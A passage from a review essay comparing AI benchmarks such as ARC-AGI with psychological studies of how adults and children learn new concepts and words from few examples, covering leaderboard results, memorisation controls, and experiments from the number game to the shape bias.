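François Chollet's ARC-AGI is the other widely used test that has a new rule in every task. In its first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area or to copy the largest shape. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The solver gets two attempts (*Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, 2026), but there are so many possible grids that guessing almost never works.

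ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out what the actions do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number first-time human players need.

The best score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition was 24 per cent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The competing systems run on limited hardware without internet access. The best commercial models score higher. The table combines percentages from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, with the standard-setting scores from Faisal.

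| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setting | ARC-AGI-3, standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The standard setting lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so a model that forgets an inference looks as if it never made it. The better setting also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. This difference explains part of the very low scores from earlier in 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified result on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of its then-current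 model's weakness to lost reasoning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. At least one model can now infer a new rule from little evidence on this type of task.

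Several differences between the tests favour ARC-AGI, which may be why GPT-6-Sol explained so few of RuleForge's rules. ARC-AGI can give a model its grids as numbers, one per cell, so the model has little to misread, while RuleForge shows pictures. A model can also check exactly whether a proposed rule fits the grids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write a program for each task, test it and revise it. That system scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with an open model and no internet access. In RuleForge, models answer without such checks, and the marking may be too harsh. GPT-6-Sol is also a different model from the ones at the top of the ARC-AGI table. The contrast fits the evidence from Bongard problems that much of the difficulty lies in seeing the pictures correctly, but nobody has run the two tests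 under matching conditions.

### Controls for familiarity

Keeping test items private is the most direct protection against memorised answers. ARC Prize (2026) argues that its hidden games can't be memorised, which is true of the games themselves. In the competition, entrants' systems run offline, so the tasks can't leak to a developer. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so testing them means sending the developers the tasks, which weakens the protection. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones. Familiarity with the public games would produce a gap like this, but those games could also be easier.

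Private items can still have a familiar format. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, models used the correct colours for ARC grids without being told which number stood for which colour, so they had evidently trained on material about ARC. Anyone can also generate large amounts of practice material. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* lists one generator that makes more examples of existing ARC rules and another that makes new tasks in the same style. A high score on private tasks therefore shows that a model can infer new rules of a type it may have practised extensively. Networks in the experiments on task diversity did the same once they had trained on enough tasks.

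Practice with a test's format can greatly improve a model's score. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 1,000 test questions from existing types of visual reasoning task. People answered 88.4 per cent correctly and GPT-5.2, by then no longer a leading model, 40.3 per cent. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 37.4 per cent without special training, while a much smaller model from the same family scored 62.3 per cent after training on the benchmark's own practice set. A general model may therefore score low because it lacks practice, and a high score after such training is weaker evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

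Newly generated rules protect against memorised answers even if the rules are public, as long as they are generated after the model's training ends. RuleForge's problems were new in October 2026. However, a generator can't guarantee that the concepts in its puzzles are new. RuleForge's rules draw on concepts from Bongard's puzzles and other known benchmarks, so only the combinations can be new, and a model may have already read some of those as ordinary phrases.

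A third control is to alter a known puzzle and see whether accuracy falls. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative sides of Bongard's problems. Claude's accuracy hardly changed (83.8 per cent against 83.5), and neither did GPT-4o's. They conclude that memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' performance. But this check is limited, because they applied it to the test in which the model already has the rule. Remembering the solution would help little in that test, and a model could use it equally well with the sides reversed. A more demanding version would rearrange the same drawings so that a different rule separated them, then ask for the rule, so that a remembered solution would lead to the wrong answer.

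Researchers can also avoid web training. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition scored lower, though on a different set of tasks. The network was presumably not trained on web text or images, and its makers can list its training data, so its score is easier to interpret than a commercial model's. The best commercial score is about 60 points higher, and it is unclear how much of that difference comes from knowing more concepts and how much from being better at finding new ones.

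## Laboratory studies of adults learning new concepts

Nobody can list all the concepts that an adult or a web-trained model has already learned. Psychologists work around this by showing people unfamiliar material, such as letters from foreign alphabets, patterns that grow by a hidden rule, or commands in a made-up language, and measuring what they infer from a few examples. Critics of fixed-category benchmarks use human learning as their standard, so their argument depends partly on how well people do in these experiments.

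### From resemblance to a rule

In the number game, Tenenbaum had eight people rate the probability that the hidden program would accept each of 30 test numbers. After one example, the ratings differed only slightly from number to number. When the example was 16, people rated 8 above 6 and 9, and 17 above 87. When it was 60, they rated 50 above 51, and 63 above 43. They evidently used both shared mathematical properties and closeness in size.

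Four examples could change this pattern. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated nearly every power of two close to 1 and nearly every other number close to 0. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same for multiples of ten, although "multiples of five" fits those examples too. But 60, 52, 57 and 55 follow no simple rule, and after seeing them people relied on closeness. Their ratings fell below one half for numbers more than about two or three above the largest example or below the smallest.

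Tenenbaum compared the ratings with three models. The full Bayesian model averages over concepts and applies the size principle. A pure similarity model, which ignores the sizes of the concepts, matched people's ratings after one example but remained too vague after four. A pure rule model uses only the smallest concept that fits the examples, so it matched the sharp judgements but was much too strict after one example. The full model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings, the similarity model for 74 per cent and the rule model for 47 per cent.

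The experiment shows how people narrow down a set of possibilities, but it is weaker evidence that they can form a new concept. Adults have learned about powers of two and multiples of ten at school, so they may only have been choosing from concepts they already had, as the weak oracle does in *CURI*.

### Language models on the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with language models on this game. They used a public dataset with 255 sets of one to four examples, in which at least nine people had answered yes or no for each test number. They gave the same sets to OpenAI's o1-mini and asked about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each.

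With only one example, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number, while people extended the concept to neighbouring numbers and to numbers that shared a property, such as being a multiple of five. The gap narrowed with more examples. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's predictions as people's were.

Bazigaran and Sohn measured the distance between answers and model predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Over all the sets, people's answers were 0.36 from the standard Bayesian model's predictions, and o1-mini's were 0.56. The model that best matched o1-mini, at 0.42, has no prior and picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable. Without a prior, the size principle fails because it favours the smallest concept that fits the examples, which for the single example 10 is "10 and nothing else".

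This larger dataset clearly supports averaging over many concepts, but gives little support to the size principle, which Tenenbaum's eight participants had seemed to follow. A version of the Bayesian model that picked the single most probable concept instead of averaging was much further from people's answers than the standard version, at 0.60. A version without the size principle was slightly closer than the standard one, at 0.33.

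The comparison with o1-mini also depends on how it interpreted the question. If it treated the examples as a complete list, "no" was the right answer for every other number. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four were well behind the best models by the end of 2026, so the difference may not hold for current models.

### New letters from one example

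Letters from an unfamiliar alphabet are new to participants, unlike powers of two, which they already know. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used the handwritten characters of Omniglot to compare people with a model that represents each character as a small drawing program.

The model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), builds a program for drawing a character. It chooses a number of strokes, assembles each stroke from short pen movements and decides where each stroke starts in relation to earlier ones. To produce a particular drawing, it runs the program with some variation in the movements, as in handwriting. It learns from 30 alphabets which movements and arrangements are common. Given one example of a new character, it searches for programs that could have drawn it. It then adjusts the best of these to each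 candidate image and chooses the candidate they fit best.

Forty people recruited online took the recognition test. They saw one drawing of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 characters from its alphabet, drawn by someone else. The table gives the error rates.

| Learner | Errors (%) |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 |
| People | 4.5 |
| Siamese network, trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0 |
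| BPL without part of its knowledge from other alphabets | 11.0 |
| Ordinary image network | 13.5 |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0 |
| Direct comparison of the images | 38.8 |
| Guessing | 95.0 |

The human figure probably understates what people can do, because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. BPL had an advantage over the networks because it learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images. Its built-in assumptions about how people draw also let it learn from less data. With only five training alphabets, its error rate was still about 4 per cent, while the ordinary network's rose to between 22 and 24 per cent.

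Lake and colleagues also gave people and BPL a single character and had them draw new examples of it. Judges then saw nine drawings by people beside nine by BPL and tried to identify BPL's set. They were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When judges watched films of the characters being drawn, they were right 59 per cent of the time, so BPL's order and direction of strokes were less humanlike than its finished drawings. When BPL could use only one stroke per character, judges were right 65 per cent of the time from the finished drawings.

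In another task, people saw a few characters from a foreign alphabet and quickly invented a new one that might belong to it. Judges comparing these with BPL's inventions identified the machine's work 49 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. However, eight of the 35 judges did significantly better than chance and ten did significantly worse. Those ten had noticed a difference but mistaken the machine's work for a person's. About half the judges could therefore distinguish the two sets, but their scores cancelled out in the average. When people and the best version of BPL invented characters without an alphabet to follow, judges were right 51 per cent of the time.

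People can do more with one example than recognise the next one. Machine-learning researchers using the benchmark built from the same characters mostly neglected these other abilities and concentrated on an easier version of recognition. In their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues found that several networks could also draw new examples, but the drawings often varied too much or too little, or ran separate strokes together. They also reported that no new system had been applied to all five of the original tasks.

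On the original recognition test, the best neural network in the progress report had an error rate of 7.3 per cent. Another network reached 1.5 per cent on characters from a single alphabet, fewer errors than people made, but its training included distorted images and rotated characters as additional classes. By 2019, people's advantage in recognition was therefore mainly that they seemed to need little background training. Most adults know one or a few alphabets, whereas the standard version of the benchmark supplies 30 or more.

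### Patterns that grow by a rule

Adults are familiar with handwriting, so when they see a new letter they already know that somebody drew it with a pen. In *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples*, Lake and Piantadosi (2019) asked whether people could work out a less familiar process from its results alone. They used figures that grow by recursion, which means repeatedly applying a rule to its own output.

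One of their rules replaces a straight line with five shorter ones: go forward, turn left, go forward, turn right, go forward, turn right, go forward, turn left, go forward. If the turns are right angles, the result is the outline of a top hat. Only the line across the top of the hat can be replaced again, so the next step puts a smaller hat on top of the first. A short program like this can produce a very complicated picture after a few steps.

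Thirty people recruited online took the first test. The experimenters described the figures as alien crystals and asked which of six pictures showed a crystal after further growth. Half the participants saw every stage so far, and the others saw only the starting line and the latest stage. Nobody received feedback. The first group chose correctly 63.5 per cent of the time and the second 66.4 per cent, so seeing the intermediate stage made no clear difference.

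Another 30 people took a harder test, in which they drew the next stage by clicking on individual lines in the figure to make them grow. Each figure had between 22 and 125 lines. The analysis excluded three people who had made everything grow on nearly every trial and one whose data were lost, leaving 26. People who had seen every stage produced exactly the right figure 59.9 per cent of the time. The table compares this group, and the corresponding group from the first test, with several models.

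| Learner | Chose the right picture (%) | Drew exactly the right figure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw every stage | 63.5 | 59.9 |
| Program-learning model | 100 | 100 |
| The same model without recursion | 30.4 | 0 |
| Similarity in an image network's features | 4.4 | 0 |
| Similarity in pixels | 30.4 | 0 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | 0 |

The image network, trained on 1.2 million photographs, did worse than guessing because it chose the picture most like the latest stage, and that picture was wrong in all but one case. A learner that matches surface appearance cannot solve these problems, because the correct answer looks different from everything it has seen.

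People struggled when they had to draw from a single stage of growth. They made 70 per cent of the individual decisions correctly, whereas leaving every line alone would have been correct for 57.7 per cent. But they got the whole figure right only 24.4 per cent of the time. Making every line grow would have been correct for 3 of the 13 figures, or 23.1 per cent, so people did not reliably beat a strategy that required no understanding of the rule when judged on whole figures.

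### Commands in a made-up language

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested whether people could learn words that act on other words. Participants answered each command with a row of coloured circles. Some words simply named a colour: "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three others were functions:

- "dax fep" means red, red, red, because "fep" repeats the colour before it three times.
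- "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first.
- "dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order of whatever stands on either side of it.

Thirty people took part online and saw two demonstrations of each function. They practised until they could reproduce the demonstrations or had gone through them three times. They were then tested on new commands with the demonstrations still on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory. An answer counted as correct only if every circle was right.

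People who passed the attention checks and the practice stage got 84.3 per cent of the new commands right. They could also combine the functions. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" then swaps the two sides to give blue, green, red, green. Their accuracy was 76.0 per cent on such combinations and 72.5 per cent on commands that were longer and required more steps than any demonstration. With everyone included, accuracy on the individual functions was 72.0 per cent.

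Lake and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks on the same 14 study commands, and none got more than 2.5 per cent of the test right. The comparison is uneven, because the networks started with random weights and the adults already spoke a language. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019), however, reports a network-based method that beat the human score of 82.8 per cent on one part of the task. The paper calls this the first time that machines had beaten people at few-shot learning, though BPL had already made slightly fewer errors than people on Omniglot.

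People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word of the command into one circle. In errors on commands with "kiki", they often kept the original order instead of reversing it.

Two further experiments showed that people brought these expectations to the task. In one, 22 participants learned that "dax" means red and had to guess the meaning of "zup", with only red and blue circles available. Eighteen answered with a single blue circle, as if two words should not share a meaning. This preference weakened when there were more colours to choose from or when examples contradicted it. In the other, 29 participants interpreted commands without seeing any examples, and 17 of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

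These expectations work as a prior. They rule out an enormous number of possible languages before the first demonstration, which helps explain why two demonstrations can be enough. They also explain some of the errors, since "kiki" violates one of these expectations.

### Categories made for a purpose

The concepts in all these experiments have precise definitions, but many everyday categories do not. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" or "things that could fall on your head". Most people have no word for these categories and have rarely or never thought of them. Barsalou considered their number "indefinitely large".

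In the first experiment, 12 students each read eight short stories about a person with a goal. For each story, they sorted six items into members and non-members of a category and ranked them from best to worst example. The students largely agreed about the ranking, with an average of 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They also agreed about which items belonged, except for a few that Barsalou had chosen because they seemed doubtful.

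Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and furniture. Twelve students rated how typical the members were, and they agreed about as much for the ad hoc categories (an average correlation of 0.56) as for the common ones (0.50). But when 20 other students named the first four members they thought of, they gave an average of 37 different answers for an ad hoc category and 20 for a common one. People can apparently judge a made-up category as consistently as a familiar one, even without a stored list of its members.

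The students in these experiments received a description of each category, so the results show that people can understand an unbounded range of categories, but not that they can infer one from examples, which is harder. Barsalou withheld the description in one experiment, which used the items getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school. Few readers would see at once that these are all "ways to make friends". The study as a whole concludes that the links from members to category are much weaker for ad hoc categories than for common ones. Human flexibility with open-ended concepts may therefore depend heavily on knowing the goal, which a typical few-shot test does not supply.

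### Which rules people find hard

The fullest evidence on how people learn logical rules comes from *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016), which tested 1,596 people on 108 concepts. *CURI* later took its grammar largely from this work. Each participant had to discover the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five objects, varying in shape, colour and size, and judged which of them were wudsy. The correct answers then appeared and stayed visible while the next set came up. There were 25 sets, or about 75 judgements, so people had far more evidence by the end than in the other experiments.

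Some concepts were simple, such as "blue" or "circle and blue". Others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object", so the same triangle could be wudsy in one set but not in another. Average accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for guessing. People quickly learned some rules about whole sets, including "one of the smallest", but others were so hard that possibly nobody learned them.

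Earlier studies had also found that some rules are much harder to learn than others. Piantadosi and colleagues cite Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) among the early studies in which people learned "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. They also cite Feldman (2000), who showed that the length of a rule's shortest description in logic predicts how hard the rule is to learn. For example, "red or square" takes fewer logical words than "red or square, but not both", which becomes "red and not square, or square and not red".

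The raw scores require some care, because certain rules are easier to guess. If a rule covers a share *p* of the objects and someone guesses yes that often, the expected accuracy is

p² + (1 − p)².

With three shapes and three colours, "circle and blue" covers one object in nine, so guessing is right about 80 per cent of the time. "Circle or blue" covers five in nine, so guessing is right about 51 per cent of the time. Some of the advantage of "and" over "or" in these scores could therefore come from guessing. "Circle or blue, but not both" covers four in nine, which also gives a guessing rate of 51 per cent, so it can be compared fairly with plain "or". It was harder, ranking in the middle third of the concepts, while "circle or blue" ranked in the easiest third.

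If people had a single basic operation for "one or the other, but not both", the exclusive rule would be as short as the plain one and should be as easy to learn. Piantadosi and colleagues used this reasoning to work backwards from learning curves to the operations people probably have. The best fit to their data came from a rich set of logical connectives plus operations that make claims about all or some of the objects in a set. Adding more powerful operations, which make claims about all or some properties, did not improve the fit.

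People's errors were also systematic. On many of the harder concepts, different participants mislabelled the same objects in the same sets, which suggests that they shared a wrong hypothesis. A participant might learn "one of the largest" when the rule was "the only largest", and be wrong only when two objects tied for largest. High accuracy therefore did not guarantee that someone had found the intended rule.

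### Programs, similarity or stored examples

Some psychologists think that people who learn a concept acquire a rule or program, while others think they store examples and judge each new item by its resemblance to them. The dispute matters for benchmarks because networks that compare embeddings work by similarity. If people do the same, these networks may need only better features.

Averaging over many possible rules can produce gradual judgements, as in the number game, so such judgements are not necessarily evidence for similarity. Barsalou found that even a category with a strict condition for membership, such as "things that can float", has better and worse examples. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) found that a model that learns logical rules by Bayesian inference agreed well with people's judgements in several well-known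 experiments.

Averages over participants can also make learning look more gradual than it is. In the "wudsy" experiment, individuals often made errors for a while and then suddenly began to answer almost perfectly. This happened at different times for different people, so the average rose smoothly. Sudden improvement is expected if people test explicit hypotheses, and is harder to explain if they slowly accumulate examples.

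Direct comparisons of the two kinds of model have mostly favoured rules or programs. Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs, in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, found that a program-based model matched people's generalisations much better than two models based on stored examples, one of which measured resemblance with features from a deep image network. Similarity failed even more clearly in the crystal experiment, and it gave no way to draw the next stage.

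But the program models had an advantage. Lake and Piantadosi gave theirs the same language that had generated the crystals, so it could learn only those concepts. With enough search time its accuracy was perfect, so they had to shorten the search to match human accuracy. With the shorter search, the model partly predicted which crystals people would find hard to recognise (a correlation of 0.58), but not which they would find hard to draw. The number of clicks a drawing needed was a better predictor of drawing difficulty. They also point out that people could have taken a shortcut in the recognition task by picking the picture that contained a smaller copy of the crystal.

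The similarity models were correspondingly weak. The image network had learned its features from photographs of everyday objects, and Lake and Piantadosi accept that different training might improve its results. The experiments therefore count against similarity measured with fixed, general-purpose features, but they do not rule out a network that has learned to represent repetition or growth. They also do not show that all human concepts are programs. Piantadosi and colleagues state that many are not, and that natural kinds in particular may need a different account.

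### What adults bring to the experiment

Every participant in these studies had decades of experience. People who play the number game have learned arithmetic, and people who copy a foreign letter have been writing since childhood. Participants in the "wudsy" study spoke a language with words for "and", "or", "all" and "the largest". Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic operations they found in adults could include some that people learned earlier in life.

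In the crystal experiment, recognising the figures as fractals, shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves, was helpful but not necessary. Participants who said they had recognised them chose correctly 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the others, who still did far better than chance. Neither programming experience nor general familiarity with fractals reliably predicted accuracy.

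The participants also limit the comparison with machines. Most of the recent studies used people in the United States who worked online for small payments, and their scores varied with effort. In the crystal experiment, time spent correlated with accuracy at 0.61. In the study of made-up commands, removing inattentive participants raised the score by about 12 points. Human scores on Bongard-LOGO also depended on effort. Averages that include careless answers understate human ability, but excluding everyone who failed the practice stage may overstate it.

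Adults can evidently apply a new rule to cases unlike the examples they learned it from, sometimes after only one example. The critics are right that this goes beyond looking up a stored category. But adults have spent decades learning concepts, so they are a poor comparison for a network trained only on miniImageNet, and none of these experiments measures how much of that earlier learning people needed.

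## Studies of children learning words from few examples

Children are the usual evidence that a few examples are enough, and they have had far less time to learn than the adults in the laboratory studies. A child may learn a new word from one example, but only after hearing a great deal of other speech. According to *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words*, children hear about 17,000 words a day, or roughly six million a year.

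### How many categories a child knows

Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) put an ordinary child's vocabulary at about 10,000 words after five years, an average of five or six new words a day. Wilkinson et al. (2003) report in *Fast mapping of multiple words* that beginners learn about three words a week, while preschoolers seem to learn many a day. At the beginners' rate, learning 10,000 words would take about 64 years.

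These figures are a poor measure of how many categories a child knows. Many words, such as "under" and "give", don't name a kind of object, and a child can recognise yellow trucks as a group without having a word for them. Children also know many words only partly. So a five-year-old's 10,000 words can't be counted as 10,000 categories. But even if only a tenth of them named kinds of object, the child would know about 1,000 kinds, compared with the 64 training classes of miniImageNet.

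### One encounter with "chromium"

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) tested what three-year-olds learn from a single casual encounter with a word. They used "chromium" as a name for olive green. A nursery teacher pointed out two trays to a child and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could pick the right tray from "not the red one" alone, and nobody said this was a lesson.

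A research assistant tested the 19 children seven to ten days later. When asked to find the chromium one among nine colours, 8 of the 19 chose olive. But 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word also chose olive, probably because it looked like the odd one out. The difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. There were other signs of learning. Eight children could do a task in which they had to say which words were colours, and four of them accepted "chromium" while rejecting the nonsense word "tearval". One child called olive something like "crum".

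Ten weeks after the first encounter, the children heard the word from their teachers twice more. When tested again, 67 per cent of those with a stable name for olive had changed it, compared with 27 per cent of a control group. Only one of the 19 had learned the word completely. Two treated it as another word for green, and eight showed no sign of learning it at all.

Carey called the first, partial link between a word and its meaning "fast mapping", and the slower process of learning the rest of the meaning "extended mapping". *Remembering New Words*, a 2013 review, credits the chromium study with first demonstrating that children can learn and retain a word's meaning after a brief exposure. However, the evidence from after the first encounter was weaker than that description suggests.

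Carey and Bartlett had expected children with many colour words to learn "chromium" more easily, but those who knew nine or more did no better than those who knew four or fewer. They contrast this with a dissertation by Rice, who taught colour words to 11 children of about the same age who knew none. These children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" and 52 to learn "green". Four of them still could not tell the two apart after 1,000 trials, and the others took an average of 430 trials to learn to do so.

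A child who knows one colour word can learn something about another from a single sentence, while one who knows none may need hundreds of trials. Learning that words can distinguish things by colour seems to take longer than learning a particular colour category.

### Finding the object and remembering the word

Markson and Bloom extended the chromium result in 1997. Their participants still remembered a single new word a month after first hearing it, according to *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011).

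Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested more words and younger children. The two-year-olds heard each of eight new names while looking at a mix of familiar and unfamiliar objects. They were excellent at picking the named object but very poor at finding it again five minutes later.

Children can pick the right object for a new word by using words they already know, without learning much about the new one. A child who sees a cup, a ball and an unfamiliar gadget, and hears "get the fep", can choose the gadget because the other two already have names. This relies on mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one name. In *Where's the Advantage?*, a set of experiments from 2021, children and adults used mutual exclusivity to match new words to objects, but after five minutes they remembered those words no better than words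 they had matched in other ways.

Children remember new words better when they get help while learning them. Horst and Samuelson's two-year-olds did retain the first four names of the session when the experimenter also drew attention to each object and named it. *Mine, Mine, Mine* cites work in which three-year-olds remembered fast-mapped words for up to a week if the experimenters repeated the names or made the objects stand out. These studies differ from Markson and Bloom's in the number of words, the children's ages and the amount of help, so the results don't contradict each other.

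Few-shot benchmarks have no equivalent of the five-minute delay. A network labels its queries with the support set still available and is not tested on the same classes later. The children's failure to retain words therefore doesn't show that they lack the ability benchmarks measure. But picking the right object is also weak evidence of concept learning, because a child can do it by elimination, without having seen a labelled example of the new word.

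### One Dalmatian or three

A better comparison with a few-shot test is an experiment in which children see labelled examples and have to extend the word to other objects. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested how broadly children extend a new word. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Two more Dalmatians called "fep" are consistent with all three meanings, but by the size principle they make the narrowest one more likely. Xu and Tenenbaum call such a run of similar examples a suspicious coincidence.

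They first tested 22 university students with photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A puppet, Mr. Frog, spoke another language and wanted help finding the other "feps" among 24 objects. They then ran the task with toys for 36 children aged three and four. The children's choices narrowed as the students' had, but were noisy, and some children were perhaps reluctant to pick more than a few toys.

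In a third experiment, with another 36 children, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. Terriers replaced the Dalmatians, which some children had found unusually interesting, perhaps because of a popular film. The table gives the percentage of objects accepted by the adults in the first experiment and the children in the third. It uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

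| Examples of the new word | Adults: other kinds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other kinds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three different kinds of dog | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

Children and adults both extended the word less widely after three similar examples than after one. The experimenter named the single object three times and each of the three objects once, so how often the children heard the word does not alone explain their responses. Children were also less willing than adults to extend a word from one dog to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have acquired this habit through long experience with words.

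Children could judge how broadly a word applied from three examples, but they probably knew the categories already. Xu and Tenenbaum doubt that the children were just translating "fep" into a word they knew, since only about half of the four-year-olds in an earlier study knew the word "animal", and "green pepper" has no single-word name. But a child can recognise a group without having a word for it. Like the number game, in which adults chose "powers of two", the experiment mainly tests how learners select from concepts they already have. Xu and Tenenbaum report similar behaviour with sets of novel objects, which is better evidence that people can learn new categories this way.

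### The dispute over timing and order

Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson (2011) argued that people extend a word more narrowly after several similar examples because they see the examples side by side, which draws attention to what they share. When the researchers presented the objects one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and participants extended the word more widely after three similar examples than after one.

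Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two groups' procedures also differed in other ways. They ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each, varying the timing, the order of the trials, how the trials were grouped and whether the words changed. They reproduced both sets of results, but only the order reliably predicted the size of the effect. The narrowing was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, in all six experiments that began with the single examples, whether the objects appeared together or one at a time. It was absent or slightly reversed in the six that began with three examples.

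Lewis and Frank propose that someone who has just seen three chili peppers treats the next one as a fourth example, and so extends the word narrowly on both kinds of trial. They are less sure why the effect sometimes reversed. The participants in these experiments were not children. The order of the trials also can't explain the results of Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments with children, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three.

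Timing seems to matter in its own right. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the trials in the first part of each session, to remove the influence of order. People extended a word more narrowly when they saw more examples, and also when they saw them together. The two effects were independent, and the effect of number was about 4.5 times as large on the scale of the statistical model. A Bayesian learner that considers only which examples it has seen would not respond to timing. Caplan also points out that Spencer and colleagues found no further narrowing when they doubled the number of successive examples from three to six, although the size principle predicts it.

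In Caplan's alternative model, the learner builds a meaning from the features they notice. If three Dalmatians appear together, the learner has three chances to notice their spots, so spots are more likely to become part of the meaning. The learner then compares later objects with this first meaning and changes it only if it fits badly. So the narrowing appears to be real, at least in adults, but it doesn't establish that people weigh up every possible meaning. Choosing between the two accounts also doesn't settle whether learners form new concepts from scratch. The Bayesian model selects from categories the learner already has, and Caplan's model combines features the learner can already detect, much as networks reuse features on standard benchmarks.

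### Four categories that taught a bias

By the age of three, children usually extend the name of an unfamiliar object to other objects of the same shape, even if the colour and material differ, a tendency called the shape bias. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* that children acquire this bias from the names they learn. In their account, a child first learns that one object is called a ball and another a cup, then that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. After learning several such words, the child concludes that object names in general go with shapes, and can apply this to a new word.

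To test the idea, Smith and colleagues trained children who were too young to have a reliable shape bias. Eight 17-month-olds came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with objects from four made-up categories, named "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each category had only two objects, which had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session, and brought out an object of a different shape and said, for instance, that it was not a wif. Eight other children had no training.

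In the tests, the experimenter named one object and asked for another with the same name. The child chose from three new objects, one matching the first in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so guessing would pick the shape match a third of the time. For words used in training, the trained children chose the shape match 88 per cent of the time and the others 36 per cent. When the word and the named object were also new, the figures were 70 and 34 per cent.

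The trained children also learned more words at home. According to their parents, they gained an average of 41 object names over about eight weeks, while the untrained children gained 14. Both groups had started with roughly 16 to 18. The two groups learned other kinds of words at similar rates.

A second experiment, with 24 children in three groups, tested which parts of the training mattered. One group received the original training. Another played with the same objects without hearing names. For the third, the experimenters regrouped the objects into two categories based on colour and two based on texture. The percentages show how often the children chose the object that matched in the relevant way.

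| Training | Trained categories, by their own property | New words, by shape | Faster growth in object names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shape categories with names | 66 | 65 | Yes |
| Four shape categories without names | 62 | 32 | No |
| Two colour and two texture categories with names | 67 | 34 | No |

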